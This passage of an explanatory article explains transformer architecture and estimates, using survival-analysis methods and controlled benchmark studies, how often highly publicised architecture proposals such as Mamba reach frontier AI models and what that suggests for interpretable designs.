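# How often new neural network architectures reach frontier AI models, and what that implies for interpretable designs

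## How language models are built and what an architecture proposal changes

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Chatbots generate essays and computer code by repeating this step. Developers first choose an architecture (the arrangement of layers and operations in the network), then train the model by adjusting billions of numerical parameters until its predictions are good. The usual architecture is the transformer. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for translating between languages, and *Efficient Attention Mechanisms for Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as the field's de facto backbone.

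Researchers have proposed improvements to the transformer and substitutes for it ever since. The essayist Gwern keeps a bibliography of dozens of papers that try to fix one weakness, the amount of computing resources it needs for long texts. As of mid-2023, Gwern judged that none had displaced the standard transformer outside a few niches. Some of those ideas have since come into wider use, mostly in combination with ordinary transformer layers.

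A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability when it is released. When a new design draws great attention in research, how often does it end up in a frontier model, and how long does that take? What does the record imply for designs that people value for safety, above all networks that are interpretable by design, whose internal computation people could read without a separate tool to decode it? Proposals differ mainly in which part of the transformer they change, so this section begins with those parts.

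### One token's path through a transformer

Given the sentence "The bridge closed after inspectors found a crack in it", a language model cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The list had 512 entries in the original transformer and has several thousand in a large model today. The vector for "it" then passes through a stack of blocks that share a layout but have different parameters. Inside each block, attention moves information between tokens, and then a feed-forward layer works on each token separately.

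For attention, the block multiplies the vector for "it" by three learned matrices to get three new vectors. Raschka, in *A Visual Guide to Attention Variants in Modern LLMs*, explains them by their roles: the query represents what information is wanted at this position, the key what a token offers for matching, and the value the content that gets passed along. Every other token has its own three. The block takes the dot product of the query for "it" with the key of each token so far (multiply the entries pairwise, add up the results), and this gives one score per token. A function known as softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. In a well-trained model "bridge" might get a large weight here, and information about the bridge would flow into the vector for "it". For all tokens at once, with the queries,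 keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the formula is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the number of entries in a key. The division by √d looks like a detail, but the dot product of two random vectors has a variance that grows with d, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores would push softmax into a region where training barely changes anything. Language models also mask out all later tokens, since otherwise the answer would be visible during training. And each block runs several attention operations side by side, known as heads (eight in the original), so that one can pick up short-range grammar while another picks up a link across paragraphs.

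The block then adds the attention output to the vector that came in. This addition is the residual connection. Since each layer only adds to what is there, the vector for "it" is a running total of what the layers so far have contributed. Interpretability researchers usually call that total the residual stream, following *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a 2021 paper by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues from the AI company Anthropic.

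Dozens of additions can make the vector's numbers drift in size, so the block also normalises the vector, rescaling it to a steady magnitude. Raschka's *Chapter 4 Concept Guides* describes RMSNorm, one of several methods for doing this and now a common one, which takes less computation than the original because it skips subtracting the mean.

The feed-forward layer comes next and processes each token separately. In the 2017 version, it expands the 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero and shrinks the result back to 512. This is the simplest and largest part of the block. According to How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a typical block has about three quarters of its parameters in this layer and a quarter in attention. A second residual addition and another normalisation finish the block. After the last block, one more matrix converts the vector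 for "it" into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and a full stop should be among the most probable.

(Attention by itself is blind to word order. The original transformer added a position signal to each vector at the start, and most current models rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position.)

### Why long texts are expensive

Before 2017, the standard tool for text was the recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that each summary depends on the previous one, so a computer has to calculate them in order. Training time therefore grows with the length of the text, however many processors are available. The transformer has no such dependency, so during training, when the whole text is already available, the hardware can process all positions at once.

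The drawback of attention is that it compares every token with every other. A text of 1,000 tokens needs a table of a million scores, and a text of 10,000 tokens needs a hundred million. Attention is called quadratic because the number of scores grows with the square of the text's length. Masking out the later tokens halves both figures, but the growth is still quadratic.

In 2017 this was hardly a drawback. Vaswani and colleagues counted n²·d operations per attention layer and n·d² per recurrent layer, where n is the number of tokens in the text and d here is the width of the vectors. Attention therefore took fewer operations whenever n was smaller than d, which was nearly always true of sentences for translation. Models now take in texts of hundreds of thousands of tokens, and at those lengths an attention layer takes more operations than a recurrent one.

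The quadratic term accounts for a small share of training compute when texts are short. *How To Scale Your Model* calculates the ratio of the compute needed to compare tokens to the compute needed for all the other large matrix multiplications in the block. With typical proportions, this ratio is T/8D, where T is the text length in tokens and D is the vector width. In a model with vectors 8,000 wide, the comparisons take an eighth as much compute as the other multiplications at 8,000 tokens, and an equal amount at about 64,000. A proposal that removes the quadratic term therefore offers little to a developer who trains mostly on short texts, and a great deal to one whose users feed in whole code repositories.

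A language model generates text one token at a time, appending each token to the text and running again. Nobody reprocesses the entire text from scratch at each step, as the research institute imec notes in *What is your GPU*. Earlier tokens can't draw on later ones, so their keys and values never change once computed, and the software stores them in what engineers call the KV cache. Bhatele and Nichols, in their university lecture slides, split the work into two stages: "prefill", when the model processes the prompt and fills the cache, and "decode", when it adds one token at a time. Each decode step compares only the newest query with the stored keys. For a text of N tokens, this reduces the number of scores per new token from N² to N, according to Machine Learning Mastery's *using a transformer model from training to inference*.

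But the cache grows in every layer with each token, and the chip has to read it again for each new one. It can reach gigabytes for a single conversation. Many of the designs below target the cache more than the n² computation in training.

### The main families of proposals

*The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) sorts designs by what a model keeps of the text it has already processed. Ordinary attention keeps a separate entry for each token, and a later token can look up any of them. The alternative is to compress everything into a fixed-size summary. This takes far less computation and memory on long texts, but the model can no longer look up individual earlier tokens.

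Linear attention takes the second approach. It replaces softmax with a simpler function so that the multiplications can be done in a different order. The layer adds each key–value pair into one fixed-size matrix, then multiplies the query by that matrix instead of comparing the query with each key. Computation then grows in proportion to sequence length, and there is no growing cache. However, the pairs interfere with one another because they share the same matrix. Later versions make old content fade, or erase an old association before writing a new one.

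State space models are similar but come from the mathematics of dynamical systems. The layer carries a state h, updates it at each token x by the rule hₜ = A·hₜ₋₁ + B·xₜ, and then reads out C·hₜ. A controls what persists in the state, B what is written to it and C what is read from it. Early versions used the same A, B and C for every token. Mamba, the best-known state space model, makes the writing, the reading and the rate of forgetting depend on the current token, so an irrelevant word can leave the state almost unchanged.

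Hybrids mix these more efficient layers with ordinary attention layers, often three to one. According to Raschka, they keep ordinary attention because the more efficient layers are less exact at retrieving specific content. Developers seem to agree. Tan and colleagues compared eleven leading open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) in September 2026, and all eleven keep some way of looking up individual tokens.

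Sparse attention keeps a separate entry for each token, but each new token uses only some of the earlier entries. The simplest form uses a sliding window of the most recent tokens. More elaborate forms use a small trained component to score earlier tokens and select which ones to use. This reduces computation, but the selection can miss a relevant passage.

Mixture of experts changes the feed-forward layer but not attention. Each block has many feed-forward layers, called "experts", instead of one, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. How To Scale Your Model gives two as the typical number. The parameter count increases many times over, while the computation per token stays roughly the same. The design adds communication between chips, because each token has to be sent to whichever chips hold its experts and back.

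Text diffusion, which *Speed Always Wins* (2025) lists as an emerging area, is unlike the other proposals. A diffusion model starts from masked or scrambled text and refines many positions together over several rounds, instead of writing from left to right. Its blocks can still be ordinary transformer blocks, so text diffusion is partly a change in how developers train and run the network.

### Replacements and modifications

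Mamba, as first proposed, replaces the transformer with a network made entirely of Mamba layers, without attention. Grouped-query attention, which Ainslie and colleagues proposed in 2023, only modifies the transformer. In a standard transformer, each attention head has its own keys and values. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set, which shrinks the KV cache, and the rest of the block stays the same.

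These changes carry very different risks for a developer. Tan and colleagues note that a developer can even adapt an already trained model to use grouped-query attention. If it disappoints, the developer loses little. A developer who adopts a full replacement has to commit an entire training run to it and hope that the software and habits built up around attention carry over.

Publicity tends to blur the difference between kinds of proposal. The forum post *Debunking claims about subquadratic attention* names five designs that have been said to solve the problem of how much compute attention needs: Kimi Linear, DeepSeek Sparse Attention, Mamba, RWKV and text diffusion. Mamba and the recurrent design RWKV replace attention, while DeepSeek Sparse Attention modifies one operation. Kimi Linear is a hybrid with the usual three-to-one mix, and text diffusion mostly changes the order in which a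 model writes text. A single success rate for all five would mean very little because they are different kinds of change.

Hybrid models also make adoption hard to count. Researchers may propose a layer as a replacement for attention, but a leading model may use it for only three quarters of the stack and keep attention for the rest. Whether the original proposal succeeded then depends on what the researchers claimed it would do.

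### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is the share of comparable past cases in which something happened. Those comparable cases are called the reference class. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes how he learned to use both through difficult experience.

In the 1970s Daniel Kahneman assembled a team to write a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year of good progress, he asked everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take. The answers clustered around two years, and the most pessimistic was two and a half. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40 percent had never finished, and he could recall none that had finished in less than seven years or more than ten. He also rated Kahneman's team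 as slightly below average.

They carried on anyway. The book took another eight years, and the schools never used it.

The team had based its forecast on what it knew about its own project: the outline, the chapters already written, and the general enthusiasm. Fox's figures came from a class of similar projects. Kahneman advises starting from the class and then adjusting for whatever is special about the case. He also warns that the near-perfect match in his own story was a fluke, and that even with a well-chosen class, the method gives only a rough idea of the answer.

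The counterparts to Fox's two figures here are the share of much-discussed designs that reached a frontier model and how long the successful ones took. Like Kahneman's team, people developing a new architecture have promising early work and no particular reason to think about other people's projects.

Choosing the reference class is harder, especially for interpretable designs. The families described above promise lower cost, or more capacity for the same cost, which developers already wanted. Interpretability has mostly been presented as a bonus. Vaswani and colleagues gave it a few sentences, as a possible "side benefit" of attention. The record of past proposals is therefore a starting point for an interpretable network, to be adjusted for what adopting the design would require of a developer. A design that replaces the whole transformer and saves no money probably has a lower chance of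 adoption than the base rate for replacements. The base rate for modifications is a reasonable estimate if the design changes a single part with little loss of speed or quality.

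## What counts as adoption, and which proposals to count

Seymour Fox could give Kahneman a figure because a curriculum team either finishes its textbook or doesn't. Adoption of a new architecture is harder to classify, because developers often take only part of an idea, and the companies behind some of the strongest models publish almost nothing about how they built them. The rules for counting have to be set first, because anyone who picks them knowing which designs won can make the success rate look as high or low as they like.

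### Which proposals enter the list

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) traces the parts of two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, back to the papers that introduced them. It catalogues 36 innovations, eight of them architectural. The catalogue works well for its purpose, which was to find out how much computing power such research needs, but it can't supply a base rate for adoption. Barnett chose innovations that developers had implemented, so the adoption rate is 100 percent by construction.

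*Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) also counts only innovations that were adopted. It lists 26 innovations from industry in order to compare companies, and each one appears in at least one of the ten largest publicly documented language models as of June 2023. Both lists therefore leave out designs that were widely discussed but never used.

The solution is to select proposals by something that was visible before the outcome. This list includes a proposal if it attracted unusual attention before any frontier model was known to use it. An award at a major research conference, wide press coverage, or a citation count far above that of other papers of the same age is enough. This rule fits the question of what becomes of designs that people get excited about. A random sample of all architecture papers would instead measure the adoption rate for proposals in general,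 which is probably much lower.

Total citations won't work here, because adoption itself increases them. Once a famous model uses a design, papers about the model cite the design too. Cottier and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem and counted only citations from the year of publication and the three years after it. That removes the advantage of older papers, but three years is long enough for a developer to adopt a design and raise its citation count. They also tried counting only the publication year and the year after, and the same five companies came out on top. This suggests that a short window loses little, although the test compared companies rather than single papers.

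Citation counts also depend on the database. For the same papers, Cottier and colleagues found about 1.9 times as many citations in Semantic Scholar as in OpenAlex, the catalogue they used. The ratio was 4.2 for OpenAI's papers and 1.4 for Xerox's. With a fixed citation threshold, the choice of database would therefore affect some laboratories' papers more than others'.

Treating a design as a candidate for adoption before it qualifies for the list would make adoption look rarer than it is. Suppose a design appears in January and wins its award in December. If a leading developer had adopted it in June, it would have failed the rule that attention must come before adoption, and it would not be on the list. A listed design therefore could not have counted as a success during those eleven months. Medical statisticians call this period immortal time, because a patient who joins a registry late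 must have survived until then. *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data* describes the remedy, which is to adjust who counts as being at risk at each point. Here, a proposal's age runs from its first public paper, but it joins the pool of candidates only on the day it qualifies.

### Three outcomes, and cases still open

A design counts as "adopted throughout" if a frontier model uses it everywhere it was meant to be used. A replacement for attention, such as Mamba, qualifies if the model has no attention layers, and a modification of attention, such as grouped-query attention, qualifies if every attention layer has the change. A design counts as "adopted as a component" if a frontier model uses it in some layers and keeps the older operation in others.

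Abandonment is harder to date than any other outcome because researchers rarely announce that they have given up on a design. A workable test is to count a design as abandoned after three years in which nobody, including its inventors, releases a new large model that uses it. The choice of three years is a judgement call. Two years would misclassify some designs that are slow to catch on, and five would leave nearly every case undecided. The date of abandonment is the end of the three years, because nobody could have known at the start that no release would follow.

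Any other proposal is right-censored, meaning that observation stops before the outcome is known. By December 2026, a design from 2025 has had less than two years to be adopted, so its absence from frontier models doesn't mean it has failed.

Evidence of adoption has to come from a technical report, published code or downloadable weights. Rumours about closed models don't count. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the leading open-weight models, even though the best closed models are ahead of them. A design that appears in no documented model is classed as "not known to be adopted", which is a weaker claim than "not adopted".

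### Whether Mamba succeeded

Mamba's inventors proposed a model without attention, and nobody has documented a frontier model of that kind. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* (2026), a catalogue of the layers inside open-weight models, shows some attention in every model it lists for 2026. Mamba has so far not succeeded as a replacement for attention.

Yet in many of the same models, most layers keep a fixed-size state, as Mamba's do. The table compares three of these models with two large models that have no such layers, using figures from the gallery.

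| Model, 2026 release | Total parameters | Fixed-size-state layers | Attention layers | Share with fixed-size state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, November | 2.8 trillion | 69 | 24 | 74% |
| NVIDIA's largest Nemotron 3, June | 550 billion | 48 | 12 | 80% |
| Alibaba's Qwen, February | 397 billion | 45 | 15 | 75% |
| MiniMax M3, June | 428 billion | 0 | 60 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4, April | 1.6 trillion | 0 | 61 | 0% |

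Whether Mamba succeeded depends on what counts as adoption. The network its inventors described was not adopted, but the kind of layer they helped make popular was. Even that second claim depends on how broadly one defines the family. Only the NVIDIA model uses a direct descendant, Mamba-2. The Kimi and Qwen layers belong to the linear attention branch, so a strict definition of descent would exclude them.

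Mamba-2's share of NVIDIA's model also depends on which layers you count. Mamba-2 accounts for 80 percent of the layers that move information between tokens, but 44 percent of all 108 layers, because the other 48 are mixture-of-experts layers.

In Kimi K3.1 Pro, the 24 remaining attention layers use DeepSeek Sparse Attention, so each token attends to at most 2,048 selected earlier tokens. Two proposals that had looked like rivals therefore both succeeded as components of the same model.

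The right definition depends on what adoption is meant to achieve. A layer that saves memory does so wherever a developer puts it, so using it in three quarters of the stack captures much of the saving. Partial adoption may do less for interpretability, because even if people can read three quarters of a network's layers, the computation they worry about could still take place in the rest. The stricter definition, which fewer designs have met, may therefore be the right one for interpretable designs.

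### What the public record misses

Closed developers disclose little, especially about their most advanced models. Cottier and colleagues had to leave out GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 for lack of public information. Their ten models therefore represent the 2023 frontier without GPT-4, which to their knowledge had the largest training run anyone had carried out.

Published model reports also have gaps. Google's report on its PaLM model describes restarting training from an earlier checkpoint to get past sudden jumps in the error. Cottier and colleagues suspected that many other teams did this without mentioning it, and they dropped the technique from their data because they couldn't tell which teams had used it. Secrecy lowers the apparent rate of adoption and lengthens the apparent lag, since the first documented use of a design may come long after its first use.

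Private testing also distorts the lag, but by making it look shorter than it is. A laboratory can work on a new design privately and publish it only with the finished model. Barnett's table credits multi-head latent attention, which compresses the KV cache, to DeepSeek's own report on its V2 model in May 2024, so the measured lag is zero. Only DeepSeek knows how long it took to get from the first idea to the finished model. Of the 17 innovations that Barnett traced in DeepSeek-V3, five came from DeepSeek itself, although Barnett warns that developers are quicker to cite their own work.

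Such a design would never enter the list at all, because it had no time to attract attention before a leading model used it. That is a real limit on what the base rate can tell anyone. It describes designs that researchers propose in public and developers later pick up or ignore. If a leading laboratory decided to build an interpretable architecture in-house and ship it, the public record would be a poor guide to its chances. (It's also impossible to say how often in-house designs fail, since laboratories seldom publish the ones that didn't work.)

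The success rate also depends on how proposals are counted. Suppose fifteen papers propose slightly different linear attention layers, and a developer uses one of them. The success rate is about 7 percent if each paper counts separately, but 100 percent if they all count as one idea. The rule here is to merge papers that share a mechanism and differ only in details, to date the merged entry by the earliest paper, and to do the merging before looking at outcomes. But a family of fifteen variants has had fifteen chances to be adopted, so its success rate is not a good estimate for a lone proposal.

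Deciding which paper came first can be hard. Cottier and colleagues tried to find the origin of pre-normalisation, which moves the rescaling step from the end of each layer to its start. One later paper credited GPT-2 and BERT, two early language models, but the team found no explicit mention of it in the BERT paper, and the GPT-2 paper cited earlier work on image recognition. They settled on a paper by Baevski and Auli, the earliest known use in a transformer. They gave up on weight decay, a standard way to keep parameters small, because they had traced it back to a mathematics paper from 1943.

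The choice of ancestor changes the lag as well as the count. Barnett's table lists multi-token prediction, a training technique in which the model predicts several future tokens at once, twice, under an April 2024 paper by Gloeckle and colleagues and under the December 2024 DeepSeek-V3 report. The lag is eight months in the first row and zero in the second.

### A success rate when some cases are unfinished

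In a hypothetical set of ten proposals, a frontier developer adopts one in the first year and researchers abandon two. Two others are so new that their records end after one year, which leaves five under observation. In the second year, a frontier developer adopts one of those five. What share of proposals reach a frontier model within two years?

The naive answer is two out of ten, or 0.20. It counts the two newest proposals as having failed in their second year, though nobody has observed that year yet.

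Medicine has long had the same problem, and Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2004), in *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis*, lay out the standard solution. They followed 305 women after breast cancer surgery and wanted the probability of dying of the disease by a given time. Some women were still alive when follow-up ended, and others had died of something else. Death from another cause is a competing event: it prevents the outcome of interest, which a mere end of observation does not. For architectures, adoption is the outcome of interest and abandonment the competing event. The probability of adoption by time t, known as the cumulative incidence, is

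F(t) = Σ S(just before tᵢ) × dᵢ / nᵢ

The sum runs over every time tᵢ, up to t, at which an adoption happens. Here dᵢ is the number of adoptions at tᵢ, and nᵢ is the number of proposals still open and under observation just before tᵢ. S is the probability that a proposal reaches tᵢ with neither outcome. Each term multiplies S by the chance that an open proposal is adopted at tᵢ.

In the first year all ten proposals are open, so S is 1. One of the ten succeeds, so the term is 1/10, or 0.10. Three proposals now have an outcome, so S falls to 0.70. In the second year one of five succeeds, and the term is 0.70 × 1/5 = 0.14. Each of the five has a weight of 0.14 instead of 0.10 because the five under observation represent all seven that were open. The total is 0.24.

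Treating abandoned proposals as unfinished too would overstate the adoption rate, because it assumes that designs researchers gave up on would otherwise have reached frontier models as often as the rest. The Kaplan–Meier estimate, the usual method for simple survival data, makes this assumption if one counts abandonment as censoring. The chance of escaping adoption then becomes 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the adoption rate comes out at 0.28. *Statistical analysis of arthroplasty register data* has an extreme example with five hip replacements. Surgeons replace three of the implants, and the other two patients die with theirs intact. The true share of replaced implants is 60 percent, but the Kaplan–Meier method gives 100 percent.

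No data can show whether abandoned designs would have done as well as the others if people had persisted with them. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* makes the general point that the independence of competing outcomes can't be tested, and recommends cumulative incidence partly because it doesn't require that assumption. Cumulative incidence measures what happened when researchers could give up on designs, a condition the next design will also face.

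Abandonment differs from death because an abandoned idea can come back. For example, the fixed-size-state layers in the table above revive the running summary of the old recurrent networks. Satagopan and colleagues' definition of a competing event allows for this, since it includes an event that changes the odds of the outcome without ruling it out, such as the preventive removal of a woman's ovaries when the outcome is ovarian cancer. A revival with a new mechanism counts as a new proposal. A revival of the same design would mean that it had been classified as abandoned too early under the three-year test.

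The formula still assumes that proposals whose records stop early would have fared like those observed for longer. This is doubtful for architectures because the proposals with short records are mostly the newest. Developers deciding whether to adopt them have already shipped hybrids, so they may be more willing to try another unusual layer, or they may feel that they have what they need. Comparing proposals from different years gives a rough check on the assumption. The list will also be short enough that a single adoption changes the result by several percentage points, so reporting estimates to a decimal place would overstate their precision.

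### Whether hype predicts adoption

Since a proposal has to attract attention to be counted, it would help to know how attention relates to adoption. The best-known theory is the hype cycle, which the consulting firm Gartner has published as an annual chart since 1995. A new technology is supposed to climb to a peak of inflated expectations, fall into a trough of disillusionment and then recover gradually as people find practical uses for it. If architectures followed this pattern, a much-hyped design that had gone quiet would probably still be adopted later.

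The evidence for the hype cycle is poor. *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014), which tries to give the idea a theoretical basis, acknowledges that researchers had had little success verifying it. Its own test, on publications and patents about organic light-emitting diodes, supports the curve only qualitatively. In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) searched Gartner's technology databases for the pattern and found that the data did not fit Gartner's reports well. They think the concept of hype is worth keeping, though not necessarily Gartner's model of it.

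Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, wrote *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016) after he couldn't find a retrospective of Gartner's hype cycle charts. His firm, Icon Ventures, said Gartner's predictions had done "not that well". The 1995 chart includes examples of all the outcomes defined above. Object-oriented programming became so common that people no longer remark on it. "Emergent computing" disappeared. Speech recognition looked nearly ready but took decades longer to mature, so a review ten years later would have had to leave its outcome open. Mullany came to believe that the typical technology doesn't follow the hype cycle, and that people think it does because of how they remember technologies emerging.

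We can infer little from these studies about what the adoption rate for neural network architectures should be. Gartner's entries are broad categories that analysts picked by judgement, and it's hard to say when something as wide as speech recognition has arrived. An architecture is narrower, and anyone can check an open-weight model's files to see whether it is there. The studies do give a reason not to assume that a design will recover after its publicity collapses.

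Fame may also help a design get adopted, because engineers write fast code for it and students fix its weaknesses. A count of famous designs can't separate that help from the quality of the original idea. An interpretable architecture known only to a few specialists gets none of this help, so even an accurate base rate from this list would probably be too optimistic for it.

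## Controlled tests of proposed architectures

A design may be missing from frontier models because it doesn't work as well as its inventors reported. Papers that propose an architecture nearly always include a comparison in which it beats a baseline, the ordinary transformer, but the inventors chose the tasks, tuned the settings and decided how much effort to spend on the baseline. In a controlled test, researchers train both networks on the same data, with the same settings and about the same amount of computation, so any difference in performance should come from the architecture.

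The usual measure is the loss on text that the model hasn't seen. The loss is the average of −log p over the tokens in the text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. Differences that matter to developers are often only one or two percent of the loss, so they are easy to confuse with luck.

### Fifty-one variants in one codebase

Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, tested more than 40 modifications this way. Their baseline had 223 million parameters and two stacks of layers, one to read the input and one to write the output. They trained each variant on about 34 billion tokens, then on three kinds of language task. They also trained each variant from scratch to translate English into German.

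"Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?" reports that most modifications brought no meaningful improvement, but it gives no total for the ones that did. Its results table has 51 variants, counting different versions of the same idea, and 15 of them finished with a lower loss than the baseline's 1.838. That count overstates the improvements. One of the 15 beat the baseline by only 0.004, which is less than the spread of 0.005 between repeated short runs of the baseline, and others used more parameters or ran more slowly. Only six lowered the loss with the same number of parameters and without slowing training.

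Five of those six are versions of the gated linear unit, in which the feed-forward layer computes two transformed copies of its input and multiplies them entry by entry. The sixth is RMSNorm, the normalisation method that needs less computation.

Narang and colleagues sorted the changes that helped into three groups. Some were simple, such as a new activation function. Some added parameters or computation. The rest came from the same codebase that the team used for its tests, and these included the two variants with the lowest losses of all, both of them mixture-of-experts designs. Home advantage is a worrying explanation for a good result, since it suggests that a gain may depend on details of the code that nobody wrote down. It may also just mean that this group had good ideas. (Noam Shazeer, one of the paper's authors, had proposed several of the gated units.)

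The 2021 test predicted adoption rather well, even though its models were tiny by current standards. Its three best results were for RMSNorm, mixture of experts, and SwiGLU, the best of the gated units. RMSNorm and SwiGLU are now ordinary parts of a transformer, and mixture of experts is common in the largest open-weight models.

Poor results in a test like this could come from faulty implementations or unsuitable settings. To check the implementations, the team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review the code. Six replied, and all six confirmed that it was correct. To check the settings, the team tried 25 configurations of one weak performer, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same block repeatedly. Only two beat the first attempt, and the better one lowered the loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still worse than the baseline's 2.182 at the same stage. This is only one case, but it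 makes poor tuning less convincing as a general explanation for weak results.

The table also gives a reason not to rely on loss alone. Transparent attention, which adds weighted shortcuts between layers, had a loss only 0.036 higher than the baseline's. But on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, it scored 54.3 against the baseline's 71.7. It scored slightly higher than the baseline on translation.

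### Seed noise and nineteen chances to be lucky

In May 2026, Zhao, Lu and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent repeated the exercise with newer ideas in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 23 billion tokens each, then retrained some of the designs at 3 billion parameters. They judged the models by average accuracy on 12 downstream tasks, such as answering science questions and supplying the last word of a passage. They describe their set as 20 modifications, but one is the unmodified baseline, so they tested 19.

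Training starts from random parameter values, and a number called the seed determines what they are. Two runs of the same design with different seeds end up with slightly different scores. Zhao and colleagues trained the baseline three times and got average accuracies of 48.20, 48.15 and 48.53 percent. The mean is 48.29 and the standard deviation is 0.21 percentage points, which serves as a noise floor. They then gave each modification a z-score:

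z = (score of the modification − mean of the baseline) / standard deviation of the baseline

Under the usual assumptions, a useless change has about a 5 percent chance of scoring more than two standard deviations from the mean. If all 19 modifications tested were useless, the probability of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or about 62 percent. To reduce that risk, the Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent among the 19 tests, so each result has to meet a threshold of 0.26 percent. In this case, that requires a z-score of about 3, or a gain of roughly 0.6 points.

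Before the correction, six changes were better than the baseline, six were worse and seven were indistinguishable from it. Only Softpick and HybridNorm were still improvements after the correction. The table shows every change that the team also tried at 3 billion parameters, with differences in percentage points of average accuracy.

| Change | What it does | Difference at 1.2B | Difference at 3B |
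|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | Sets below-average attention weights to zero | +0.93 | +0.95 |
| HybridNorm | Normalises before attention but after the feed-forward layer | +0.67 | Training failed |
| QK-Norm | Rescales queries and keys before comparing them | +0.53 | +1.39 |
| Sandwich Norm | Normalises both before and after each layer | +0.51 | +0.99 |
| ReLU² | Squares the feed-forward layer's activations | +0.49 | +0.93 |
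| Selective Attention | Lets some heads mask tokens for other heads | +0.45 | +1.07 |
| QK-Norm + GeGLU | Combines QK-Norm with a different gated unit | +0.34 | +1.69 |
| Selective + QK-Norm | Combines the two changes | +0.23 | +1.18 |
| HyperConnections | Keeps more than one residual stream | −2.03 | Training failed |
| Attention Residuals | Weights the outputs of earlier layers | −6.11 | −6.67 |
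| SSMax | Sharpens softmax as texts get longer | −6.21 | Training failed |
| Sigmoid Attention | Weights each token independently of the others | −16.12 | −18.03 |

The z-scores make the results look more certain than they are, because they treat a standard deviation estimated from three runs as exact when it is very uncertain. Softpick is one of two modifications that the team trained three times, and its worst run beat the baseline's best. A direct comparison of the two sets of three runs gives a p-value of 0.0053. Zhao and colleagues argue that this p-value needs no correction for multiple comparisons because it concerns a single method. But Softpick got its extra runs because it was the strongest of its type, so the correction should still apply, and multiplying by 19 raises the p-value to 0.10. The gain is probably real, but it isn't significant after correction unless you trust the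 estimated standard deviation.

HybridNorm's failure at 3 billion parameters looks systematic. Training broke down with all three seeds the team tried, each time between steps 2,800 and 3,500, shortly after the learning rate peaked. Other researchers had already shown that normalising after a layer lets activations grow with depth, and the larger model has 28 layers, compared with 24 in the smaller one. A different learning rate might have prevented the failure, but a developer about to start an expensive training run would still want to know that the design worked in a small model and failed in one only two and a half times larger.

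### Why the headline is too pessimistic

All seven candidate improvements that finished training at 3 billion parameters still outperformed the baseline. Two of them had z-scores below 2 in the smaller model, including QK-Norm with GeGLU, which had the largest gain at 3 billion parameters.

However, the team's 3-billion-parameter baseline score comes from a single run. All seven comparisons use that score, so they aren't independent confirmations, and an unlucky run would inflate every gain. The designs' average gain rose from 0.5 points to 1.2, which could be due to scale, a poor baseline run, or both. Bad luck probably doesn't explain the whole result, because the smallest of the seven gains is more than four times the noise floor from the smaller model.

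So the conclusion that "most modifications do not transfer" partly reflects the strictness of the test. A change that truly adds 0.4 points would usually fail it, yet a developer who could combine several such changes would find them useful. Still, the gains are small, and none reached two points at either size.

The seven changes that made no detectable difference are encouraging for interpretable designs. That result is disappointing for their inventors, who wanted better models, but an interpretable design would succeed by matching the baseline, because its benefit is that people can understand it. Thirteen of the 19 changes were no worse than the baseline at 1.2 billion parameters, which suggests that a transformer can be altered a fair amount without performing worse. But most of these changes were small, and making a network readable may require a much larger one.

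### What the shared recipe left out

The models processed texts of only 1,024 tokens. By the T/8D ratio from How To Scale Your Model, comparing tokens with one another took about a sixteenth as much computation as the other large matrix multiplications. A design that reduces the computation attention needs on long texts could therefore save very little here. Zhao and colleagues also excluded linear attention and state space models, so their study provides evidence about modifications but not about replacements such as Mamba.

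The team also required every design to use the baseline's settings, because tuning each one separately would bring back the unequal effort that a controlled test is meant to remove. Narang and colleagues had argued that a useful improvement shouldn't depend much on its settings. That standard is reasonable for a change that anyone can drop into any model, but too strict for predicting what a frontier developer will do, since the developer can retune everything around a design it likes.

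The team also simplified some of the methods, so a poor result for one of these versions is weak evidence about the full design. The original HyperConnections design mixes several streams of information before and after each layer, but the shared code gave no access to the layer's input, so the Tencent version mixes them only after each layer. Tencent's version of Selective Attention builds a mask within each layer, while the original accumulates one across layers.

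The reported results for Sigmoid Attention are also inconsistent. Zhao and colleagues argue that loss is a poor guide for changes to attention, because the model's loss was only 2.4 percent above the baseline's while its average accuracy fell by 16 points. They report that accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage dropped from 42 percent to almost zero, and that the other 11 tasks lost three to eight points each. Those losses average at most 11 points, so either the task results or the 16-point figure must be wrong. The general warning about loss agrees with the older result for transparent attention, but the size of the accuracy drop in this example is doubtful.

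### One design with opposite results

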